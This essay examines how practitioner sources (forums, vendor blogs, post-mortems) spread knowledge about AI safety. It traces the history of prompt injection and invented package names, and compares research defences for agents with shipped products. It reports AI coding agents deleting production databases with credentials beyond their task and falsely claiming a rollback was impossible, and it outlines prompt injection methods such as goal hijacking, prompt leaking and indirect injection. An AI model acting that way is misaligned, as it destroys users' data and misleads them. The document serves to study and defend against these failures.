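# How knowledge about the safety of deployed AI models spreads outside academic papers

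## What practitioner sources are and who writes them

When a company puts an AI model into a product, the people who run the product learn how it fails. Some of them write about these failures on forums and company blogs, in the code of open-source projects, and in incident reports. Academic researchers study many of the same failures and publish papers. Anyone who wants to know how safe AI models are in use has to draw on both kinds of writing, which differ in how quickly they appear, why people write them, and how much they are checked before publication.

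Practitioners can publish accounts of an incident months before academics do. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding tool deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Customers were using the database, and the tool deleted its backups too. The founder, Jeremy Crane, published a long account on X the next day. It had more than 6.8 million views four days later, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, had published its own account by 28 April. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), an academic preprint that discusses the case, appeared in November, more than six months after the deletion.

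Crane described a single deletion, down to the command that the tool sent. Kaya and colleagues took longer to publish, but the extra time let them run 9,468 trials of small AI models on nine database systems and count how often the models permanently destroyed data. Dividing that count by the number of trials gives a failure rate. Crane's post doesn't include the total number of uses, so nobody can work out from it how often coding tools delete databases. The post was also out of date within a day. Crane had written that PocketOS lost three months of reservations, but on 26 April he reported that Railway had recovered the data.

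### The basic terms

A practitioner is someone who builds, runs or secures a product that uses an AI model, rather than someone whose job is publishing research. A model is deployed when it serves real users or acts on real systems. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses tools and acts on the results. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

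A guardrail is software around a model that checks, blocks or changes its inputs, outputs or actions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) acknowledges that guardrails miss some harmful requests and also produce false positives, wrongly blocking legitimate requests or actions. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. Kaya and colleagues tested for it by hiding an instruction in a customer-support note and then asking the agent to summarise the latest notes.

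Most of what practitioners write is grey literature, meaning material issued outside journals, conferences and commercial publishing, such as blog posts, reports, documentation and forum threads. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of grey literature, cites a finding that about one in five secondary studies in software engineering (studies that summarise other studies) draw on such material. Readers can infer little about quality from the label, which covers both government reports and tweets, so reviewers have devised grading schemes. The one in *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026) puts blogs, emails and tweets in the lowest tier.

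### Four channels

The fastest reports appear on forums, question-and-answer sites, social media and chat groups. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), a study of software testers, notes that practitioners rarely publish academic papers and instead share their experience in places like these. For products built on language models, *LLM Code Smells* (2026) says that research literature gives "a delayed and partial view", while forums, engineering blogs and public fault reports record practice almost as it happens.

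People post for others who have run into the same fault. Usually they want an answer, though some want to warn others or get a vendor's attention. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the PocketOS data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact, the same weekend Crane's post was spreading.

Nobody checks a forum post before it appears. Moderators, where a forum has them, mostly remove spam and abuse, so correction is left to readers who reply, and they catch some errors and add others. In the online discussion of Crane's post, one reader suspected that PocketOS did not exist, and another answered with the company's news page, whose oldest item dated from 2021. A third wrongly supposed that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. Readers also cannot supply facts that only the vendor has, which may include the most important fact in an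 early report. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, and the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin documented the loss in a series of posts. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had wiped records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Kaya and colleagues recount that Replit's rollback then restored the data.

Vendor blogs supply some of those missing facts. Companies that sell models, hosting or security tools write them for current and potential customers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side of the PocketOS incident. A deletion through Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately and could not be undone. The agent's token gave access to the whole account.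 Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway had since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Much of the rest of the post is promotion. Abdelwahab presents Railway's agent, its command-line tool and a server that connects outside agents to Railway, and writes of the server that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", with no test to support the claim. Cooper had already told followers on X that the incident made Guardrails, a Railway product, "very topical". Its two live policies at the time covered public web addresses and public network connections, and neither would have stopped the deletion. A vendor's staff decide what such a post contains, and outsiders can test only parts of it. Any Railway customer can delete a volume through the API and see whether the 48-hour delay applies. Customers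 have to trust what the company says about how it stores its off-site backups, although the recovery of the PocketOS data is decent evidence that the backups exist.

Open-source guardrail repositories hold code that anyone can read, run and change. Vendors' engineers, volunteers and some academics write it for developers who need a filter but don't want to build one. The writers gain users, free fault reports and a reputation, and some sell a paid version. This channel has the most formal checks in advance. On most established projects, a maintainer reviews each proposed change and automated tests run before it is accepted. Afterwards, users report faults on the issue tracker, a public page where maintainers reply. Code review establishes that a filter does what its writer intended, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the filter stops. Kaya and colleagues published the code of two filters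 that refuse dangerous database commands, one that matches keywords and a stronger one that first puts the command into a standard form. They also listed the ways they knew of getting past each filter, which a company selling the same filters would have a reason to leave out.

A post-mortem is a type of incident write-up, usually by the operator, that explains what failed, why, and what was changed. Operators write them for customers who want reassurance and for engineers elsewhere who run similar systems. A candid post-mortem can win back trust, but it can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers often see the draft first. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people who deal with security breaches, including 28 lawyers and 20 technical investigators. Most of the breach lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommended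 fixes in writing. One investigator estimated that lawyers ask for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and another described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

Woods and colleagues studied breaches, mostly in the United States, rather than failures of AI products. Lawyers seem likely to treat the two alike where customers have lost data, and if they do, the post-mortems that reach the public are an unusual sample. A cautious lawyer would have cut Railway's admission that its API deleted volumes with no undo. But millions of people had already read Crane's version, so silence would have gained the company little.

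Outsiders also write up incidents, mainly for incident databases. These collect reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and sort them by a common scheme. Their editors work largely from press coverage and can repeat its mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page qualifies its account of the PocketOS deletion with "reportedly". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-written summary that lists "significant data loss" under the date 27 April, the day after Crane announced the recovery.

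### Why practitioners seldom write papers

*Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022) draws on interviews with 45 people and observation of 90 in projects that paired companies with research groups. Engineers in those projects were often reluctant to put their names to scientific articles because they feared giving away trade secrets or exposing flaws that would make the business look bad. Some employers vetted every outside publication. The rounds of proofreading and the wait for reviewers also put engineers off.

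Academics and engineers are also rewarded for different things. Papers bring academics grants and reputation, as *Navigating the challenges in creating complex data systems* (2022) points out, whereas an engineer's employer pays for a product that works. One software engineering researcher quoted in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) asks why an academic should maintain a good tool when maintenance does not lead to more papers.

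Practitioners' results can also be too narrow for a journal, because they usually concern one product, with its own users, model version and settings. In one project from the 2022 collaboration study, researchers set out to repair faulty sensor data from factory machines. Their industrial partner saw no benefit in this, even though it was in the project plan, and preferred a simpler way of profiling the data that it could use at once. Similarly, if a team finds the one setting that stops its chatbot from leaking order numbers, the finding is valuable to the team and to anyone with the same set-up, but hard to turn into a paper.

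Kaya and colleagues are an exception, but their case is consistent with the explanation. They work on LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and open-source projects have few trade secrets to protect.

### What peer review checks

In peer review, other experts read a manuscript and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. Their reasons usually stay private, but some security conferences now print them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff who monitor company networks for attacks, lists three reasons it was accepted at a 2027 conference: the topic was timely, the participants held a range of roles, and the study design suited the questions. These reasons concern relevance and method. The reviewers could not check whether the interviewees described their workplaces accurately, and reviewers of experimental papers seldom rerun the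 experiments.

Peer reviewers also miss errors of method. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, such as test data that the model may have seen in training, or a model name too vague to identify the version tested. Two people read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls present. The count includes pitfalls marked "likely present", for which there was no direct proof. A pitfall does not make a result false, and some are hard to avoid. But a paper that does not identify the model version is of little use to a practitioner who wants to know whether a defence works on a particular model.

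Preprints on arXiv, the free online repository where Kaya and colleagues posted their study, get more checking than blog posts but less than reviewed papers. Moderators quickly check that a submission fits its subject area and is likely to interest researchers. If it looks acceptable, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, "the moderator does nothing" and the paper goes up. Data & Society, a research institute, repeats a description of this process as less "peer review" than "career review", meaning a quick look at whether the writer knows the field. Rising submissions are straining even this limited check. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counts 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and attributes part of the growth to AI tools. Since 1 October, one person may submit only two papers a month, the blogger telescoper (2026) reports.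 The computer science section also rejects position papers and literature reviews that no journal or conference has accepted, which gives practitioners with an argument to make another reason to post it on a blog.

A preprint can include safeguards that don't depend on peer review. Kaya and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses on 8 October, before collecting any data, and then reported that four of the seven had failed the test they had set. Most blog posts and many reviewed papers give readers less protection against selective reporting.

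### A precedent in computer security

Computer security went through something similar a generation ago. The online magazine *Phrack* began in 1985, and Lunceford (2009), in *Building Hacker Collective Identity One Text Phile at a Time*, writes that both hackers and the professionals who defended telephone and computer networks read it. In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could describe a software flaw and discuss how to fix it. Few universities taught such things at the time. A 1995 guide in the *Bugtraq mailing list archives* recommends both Bugtraq and *Phrack* to network administrators for keeping up to date. Bassill, in *Reading Bugtraq religiously*, recalls that books described categories of flaw, while the list showed what a particular flaw looked like and how its fix worked.

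Public disclosure on the list also put pressure on software companies to repair their products, according to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*, much as Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post. The US government's vulnerability database later came to include more than 120,000 references to the list, according to a press release for the list's relaunch (Bugtraq, 2026). Teaching about AI security has also begun to draw on practitioners. The reading list of *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025), a university course, includes a ranking of risks by OWASP, a volunteer security organisation, and exercises from PortSwigger, a company that sells testing tools.

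Many reports about AI products are harder to confirm than the reports that earned Bugtraq its reputation, which weakens the comparison. A Bugtraq reader could often install the same version of the program and see the flaw for themselves. An agent may behave differently on a second run, and the company may have updated the model under the same name since the report, a pitfall that Evertz and colleagues describe.

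That leaves three questions about practitioners' writing on AI. What do practitioners know that isn't in papers, now that researchers have begun to measure how much the systems in papers differ from those in products? How reliable is that knowledge, when so much of it comes from people who are selling a product or explaining a failure? How should we weigh it alongside papers when judging whether an AI system is safe?

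## Two findings traced from first post to standard

Practitioners described two well-known faults in language-model products before most researchers had studied them. One is prompt injection, and the other is that coding models recommend software packages that do not exist. Most early posts and papers on prompt injection carry exact dates, so a reader can trace what each writer added, dropped or corrected. The dates for the finding about nonexistent packages are less exact.

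### Who found prompt injection first

On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety startup, emailed OpenAI about a fault in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to developers. A user could type an instruction that overrode the developer's own, a fault Preamble called "command injection". OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept its report private, following the custom of responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a fault gives the vendor time to fix it before telling the public.

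Preamble's team did write a paper, however, and posted it on arXiv on 5 September 2022. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues reported "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3 and looked for it in other models. The abstract is about text classification and small changes to the input, so a developer building a translation app would have had little reason to read it.

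A week later Riley Goodside, a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted several examples on Twitter. Goodside had told GPT-3 to translate a passage, and the model instead followed an instruction inside the passage. The tweet was posted on 11 or 12 September. A blog post of 12 September dates it to "yesterday", while the copy in the AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* is dated 12 September. A difference in time zones would explain this. The lags below are counted from 12 September, so each could be a day too short.

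In the blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) gave the fault its present name and explained why it mattered to anyone with a product. Developers were joining their own instructions to whatever text a user supplied, and the model received the two as a single string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. He also found that an attacker could get an application to reveal its developer's instructions.

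Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped that model makers could offer something similar, but he did not know whether they could build it. Readers soon sent counter-evidence, which he added to the post. One pointed out that a version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately and was still vulnerable to the attack. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format, but another reader found a way around that. On 13 April 2023 Willison added that separating instructions from input looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models.

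Attackers could use prompt injection without reading a paper about it. On 15 September, three days after Goodside's post, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot run by the jobs site Remoteli.io and made it repeat embarrassing phrases. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

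Slashdot quoted an early version of that article, which credited the discovery to Goodside alone. The corrected version credits Preamble's paper with the discovery and Goodside with bringing it wide attention. Preamble published its emails to OpenAI on 22 September, and the next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed priority in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). In December, Selvi (2022) credited both Cefalu and Goodside in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group, but wrote that the fault stayed under responsible disclosure until Goodside released it, which overlooks the paper of 5 September.

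A company found the fault and told the vendor privately, then published a paper a week before Goodside posted about it on social media. But the post and the blog reached developers in a way the paper had not. Willison learned of the paper from a reader of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and linked to it as "very recent" work on the same issue.

### What the later papers added

Perez and Ribeiro submitted *Ignore Previous Prompt* on 17 November 2022, 66 days after Goodside's post. They divided the attacks into goal hijacking, in which the attacker gives the model a new task, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts the developer's instructions. Willison's post already included both. The paper mainly added measurements of how often the attacks worked. Perez and Ribeiro built a program that assembled attacks systematically and ran them against 35 application prompts. Hijacking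 succeeded in 58.6 percent of attempts and leaking in 23.6 percent. Those rates apply to the GPT-3 of 2022, but other researchers could repeat the method on newer models.

The next paper changed how people understood the danger. In *More than you've asked for*, dated 23 February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that earlier work assumed an attacker who types to the model directly. They described an indirect attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or code file that the model reads while working for somebody else. That user becomes the victim, and the attacker may be able to steal their data. The idea came partly from a public incident in which Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, turned hostile to a user after reading that user's critical post about it.

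The first version of the paper had thin evidence. Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on an older GPT-3 model, fed it prepared pages, and demonstrated six attacks. They reported that in one of the attacks, the model often failed to follow the planted instructions. The revised paper, retitled *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), added attacks on real products, including Bing Chat, which by then ran on GPT-4.

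| Date | Event | Days from Goodside's post |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Preamble reports the fault privately to OpenAI | 132 before |
| 5 September 2022 | Branch and colleagues post their paper | 7 before |
| 12 September 2022 | Goodside posts examples and Willison names the fault | 0 |
| 15 September 2022 | Twitter users hijack the Remoteli.io bot | 3 after |
| 22 September 2022 | Preamble publishes its private report | 10 after |
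| 17 November 2022 | Perez and Ribeiro submit their paper | 66 after |
| 5 December 2022 | Selvi publishes a guide for security staff | 84 after |
| 23 February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe the indirect form | 164 after |

The lags would be longer if measured to publication at a conference or in a journal instead of to a preprint. Practitioners and academics are also hard to separate here. Branch and colleagues wrote for a company, Perez and Ribeiro's work appears on the site of the software firm AE Studio, and Greshake listed both Saarland University and a security company as affiliations. People with industry ties may well have been quicker to notice and write up a fault in commercial products.

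### From a name to a standard

The OWASP list of risks for language-model applications began in spring 2023, when its founder collected papers and blog posts and then had ChatGPT draft a version, according to O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Academics soon cited practitioners in turn. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) cites Willison's posts, Selvi's guide and the 2023 OWASP list alongside Perez and Ribeiro. Prompt injection is first of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 edition, according to *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026). Prompt injection also has an entry, CWE-1427, in MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

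Part of the meaning of "prompt injection" was lost as the term spread. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (June 2025) complained that many people now took it to mean a user tricking a model into saying something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. A developer who confuses the two may decide that prompt injection is the model maker's problem and leave customers' data exposed. In their summary of the OWASP entry, Singh and colleagues describe prompt injection as manipulating a model's behaviour "via malicious prompts", a phrase that covers both. The confusion is understandable, since users typed the malicious text themselves in the first public demonstrations.

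The comparison with SQL injection also remained in use after its author began to doubt it. Around 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The agency published a correction, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, on 8 December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. This was 970 days after Willison added his own doubts about a SQL-style fix, whereas the finding itself had gone from a tweet to its second paper in 66 days. Developers who trusted the comparison in the meantime could reasonably have expected a complete fix.

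Dates on web pages can also mislead. Willison's post of 12 September 2022 describes an attack that happened three days later, because he kept adding to it. Preamble has a copy of its 2022 account on a page dated 2 March 2026. An arXiv page lists the submission date of each version, so it is better evidence of who came first.

### How academic defences reached developers

Knowledge also travelled from papers to practitioners, often through Willison. In April 2023 he had proposed a defence on his blog that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and operates the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and it returns only a label, such as "summary 1", which the privileged model can pass along without seeing the summary itself.

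Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there. The researchers' system, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a short program and records where each value in the program came from. Before sending an email, CaMeL checks whether the address came from a trusted source. If not, it can block the email or ask the user.

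Willison (2025) explained all this to developers on 11 April 2025 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, nearly two years after publishing his own design, and said that the flaw was new to him. His blog had attracted plenty of readers in that time, but he learned of the problem only from researchers who had worked through the design. He also passed on the researchers' caveats that somebody has to write and maintain the security rules, and that users who face constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything.

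Two months later Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, described a paper with six defensive designs, including one of his own. He remarked that he had never had the patience to write a formal paper on the subject. All six designs are meant to prevent untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering a consequential action. The paper suggests letting a coding agent see outside documentation only as a strict list of function names, each up to 30 characters long, and Willison wondered whether an attacker could fit a harmful instruction into 30 characters. His post credits the paper to 11 authors but names 14.

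These designs help people who build agents, but do little for people who connect ready-made tools to an assistant at home or at work. On 16 June 2025 Willison offered those users a rule of thumb he called the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft. Willison supported the rule with a list of 17 products in which researchers had reported such attacks since April 2023. The vendors had fixed nearly all of these products promptly. The list is good evidence that the weakness recurs across companies, but it can't show what share of products have it, because it doesn't include how many products researchers tested.

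Companies and academics both adopted the rule. Meta's *Practical AI agent security* names it as an inspiration and advises developers to give an agent no more than two of three similar properties at once. Willison described Meta's version to his readers on 2 November 2025, in simonw (2025), *New prompt injection papers*. A survey from May 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), credits him with the term. *ASTELD* (2026), from August, attributes the term to a Microsoft security analysis of one agent, OpenClaw, instead of the post that defined the rule. It also widens the third condition from sending information out to acting on external services.

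### Invented package names

Programmers usually rely on packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. In June 2023 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, reported on the company's blog that ChatGPT sometimes recommended packages that did not exist. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can collect the names that a model invents most often and publish malicious code under them. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that this spares attackers from having to guess which names programmers will type.

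The large measurement came about a year later, in June 2024, when Spracklen and colleagues released *We Have a Package for You!* as a preprint. They presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to *PackMonitor*, they put around 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected over a million package recommendations. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, and for open models the figure was 21.7 percent. Lanyado had already shown that the attack was feasible, and Spracklen and colleagues added rates that could be compared between models on a common set of questions. Those rates are now out of date because the leading companies have since replaced the models several times.

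In April 2025 Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term "slopsquatting" for this problem, from "slop", slang for careless AI output, and "squatting" on a name. It had taken nearly two years for the problem to get a catchy name, while prompt injection was named within about a day of Goodside's post. Most researchers still write "package hallucination", so someone who searches for only one of the terms will miss much of the work that uses the other.

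The measured rate of invented package names depends on how they are defined. If an attacker registers an invented name, a later registry lookup will class it as real, so the measured rate would fall just as the danger grew. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore also counts as invented any package first registered after the model's training data ended. It separates names that a model invents unprompted from cases in which the question mentions a fictional package.

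*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) corrects for another error, which is counting parts of Python's standard library as invented packages. These parts come with Python and may be missing from the package registry. Across eight models, 24.7 percent of the Python packages were invented, but including standard-library names raised the figure to 32.3 percent. Giving the models reference material to consult cut the corrected rate to 11.5 percent, the best result of the seven methods compared. Three of the other methods raised the rate.

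Spracklen's study and the 2026 study used different models and questions, so the 24.7 percent figure does not show that models have become worse. The 2026 group also included some very small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the names it produced (48,330 of 100,896). A company that uses a leading commercial assistant cannot estimate its own risk from either study and would do better to check the assistant's suggestions against a list of approved packages.

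Researchers have since extended the work to other languages. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined commands for installing packages in Go, which identifies packages by web address, and found that models had invented more than half of the addresses they gave on the code-hosting site GitHub. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a similar study of Rust, calls the work by Spracklen and by Krishna "foundational" and starts its history of the subject there, leaving out the security firms. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) cites Lanyado, but for a 2024 follow-up he wrote at another company, Lasso Security.

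OWASP's ten risks for 2025, as Singh and colleagues list them, include an entry for prompt injection but not for invented packages. The entries closest to invented packages are supply-chain vulnerabilities and misinformation. Prompt injection may have its own entry because it applies to almost any product that reads outside text, while invented packages concern only products that write or install code.

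### How far two cases can be generalised

Both findings became famous, which makes their histories easy to trace. These histories show that a finding can go from a company to a paper within months, that a blogger can carry defences in the other direction, and that credit and definitions can change along the way. The lags of 66 days, 164 days and about a year are only examples and may not be typical.

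The two cases also don't show how many findings never leave a forum. If an engineer described a fault in 2023 and no researcher noticed, there would be no citations to trace. To estimate the share of findings that reaches the literature, somebody would have to collect every fault report posted on a forum in a given month, including forgotten ones, and search later papers for each.

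## What papers study compared with what deployed systems use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted how many papers from leading companies and universities dealt with the risks of AI products in use. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared the defences that researchers propose for agents with those that companies ship.

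### How much research concerns deployment

Strauss and colleagues chose five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose title or abstract included terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

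To find the papers on safety and reliability, they first searched the collection for words such as "risk", "testing" and "privacy", which removed about half of it. They then used an OpenAI language model to keep only the papers that concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used the model to sort these into eight categories, based only on titles and abstracts. The paper gives the model three different names (o3-mini, o4-mini and 4o-mini), so another team would struggle to repeat the sorting exactly.

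Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit in proportion. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies had 1,527.

Only 67 of the companies' papers (4 percent) and 217 of the universities' (6 percent) dealt with the topics that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes in deployment, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. The percentages are shares of all of each group's generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 on safety. An appendix gives smaller adjusted totals for the two groups, which would raise the shares to about 5 and 7 percent.

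The high-stakes papers came from another keyword search. The medical terms were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper on diagnosis that mentioned only doctors and patients. Only 26 percent of the medical papers it found and 18 percent of the finance papers counted as safety research. The real share of papers on safety in these fields could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures, though it is probably small.

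Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while universities published 53. The gap was much smaller on accuracy, with 24 papers from companies and 28 from universities, perhaps because hallucinations and coding errors drive away paying customers. The two groups together published only 22 papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none of these covered addiction to chatbots. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which make up much of what guardrails do.

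Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies describe a system's tests and risks, and product promotions. That is reasonable in a study of research, but it means the 4 percent measures what companies publish as research, not what they know. A company could track misinformation across millions of conversations without writing a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the conversation logs and internal incident reports. Outsiders mostly have press reports and a few public collections of chats.

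Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the gap, since evidence of harm can hurt sales and be used in court. The count fits that explanation but doesn't test it. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, yet their share of work on deployment was only two points higher. They may have published little on deployment because they couldn't get the data.

### Which defences products ship

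By March 2025 the companies had published very little on the safety of agents. Wang and colleagues covered agents specifically, and their data run to April 2026. They examined 59 papers, 21 production systems (including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) and 26 security plugins. They looked for defences in which a person plays some part, even if that person only writes the request, and sorted them into five categories:

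- Scope settings limit what an agent can reach. A user might confine it to one project folder and cut off its network access.
- With runtime approval, the agent stops before an action and asks the user for permission.
- Written policies are rules about what the agent may do. Some are plain sentences in a text file, and others are in a formal language that a program can enforce.
- Trust labels mark data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the system uses the marks to decide what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues put Google DeepMind's CaMeL in this category.
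- Intent anchoring compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for and flags or blocks those that don't fit. The user does nothing beyond writing the request.

| Defence | Papers (of 59) | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0 |

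Wang and colleagues count as many papers on written policies as on trust labels and intent anchoring combined, and no more on intent anchoring than on runtime approval. This contradicts their description of trust labels and intent anchoring as the categories that academics study most. The figure of 14 systems with written policies may also be too high, because the detailed list behind it has 14 sets of rules from 11 products, including three sets from Claude Code.

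Papers and products also differ in how they enforce written policies. Seven of the 13 papers use a separate program that applies the rules without a language model. Five of the 14 product entries put the rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them, so a prompt injection can override them. Four product entries let ordinary users write the rules, which none of the papers proposed.

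### Whether adoption shows what works

Wang and colleagues treat the product counts as a natural experiment. They believe that 21 teams working independently settled on defences that involve people because they had learned from experience that these were more reliable. But the study relied on public documents, which show what a team built more often than why. The teams also compete in the same market and can copy one another's features, so their choices are not 21 independent tests.

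Some defences are easier to build than others. A developer can add an approval prompt with a dialog box, whereas trust labels have to follow data through every tool the agent uses. Wang and colleagues reject effort as an explanation because products hadn't adopted even the designs that require little work from users, but their argument doesn't consider the work required of developers. How hard a defence is to build is a weaker explanation for the absence of intent anchoring, which can be as simple as one more model call before each action.

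Approval prompts also shift responsibility to the user. If a user clicks "allow" and the agent deletes a database, the company can blame the user for approving the action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 widely used agents, similarly found that business platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave customers to set them up. The platforms may do this to avoid blame, but they may also do it because their customers have very different needs.

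A count of zero in April 2026 could also just mean that companies hadn't adopted these techniques yet. The oldest trust-label papers date from 2024, and one of the five papers on intent anchoring appeared in March 2026, a month before the survey ended.

Wang and colleagues offer two further explanations for the lack of intent anchoring. Customers may not value a safeguard they never see, and they may resent an agent that refuses a request for no visible reason. Either reaction could keep an effective defence out of products, which weakens the claim that adoption shows what works.

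The zeros also depend on definitions. Salesforce labels data inside its platform, but Wang and colleagues left this out because users can't see the labels. They did count academic designs for intent anchoring that run without the user's knowledge. They would have missed a company that ran such a check without documenting it.

### Products that now check the user's intent

The survey's count of zero for intent anchoring was already doubtful when the survey ended. In December 2025, Google announced that a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, would vet the actions of the agent in its Chrome browser. 9to5Google reported that this model mainly checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, and vetoes the action if it doesn't. Gülen (2025), in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents*, expected a wider rollout in the following months. Chrome does not appear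 in the survey's product tables.

Claude Code does appear there. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of automatic approval on 24 March, before the survey's cut-off. In this mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions and blocks any that it judges dangerous or unauthorised. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files that the agent has read, which protects it from prompt injection. It treats anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

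OpenAI's Codex had something similar at about the same time. Vaughan (2026) described its "guardian" agent on 8 April in *Codex CLI Approval Framework*. OpenAI says that in the version it calls Auto-review, a separate agent considers the user's intent, among other things, when Codex requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally works. OpenAI describes this as a change of reviewer, since the agent replaces the person who would have answered the prompt. Wang and colleagues might therefore classify it as runtime approval, though they acknowledge that the two categories overlap.

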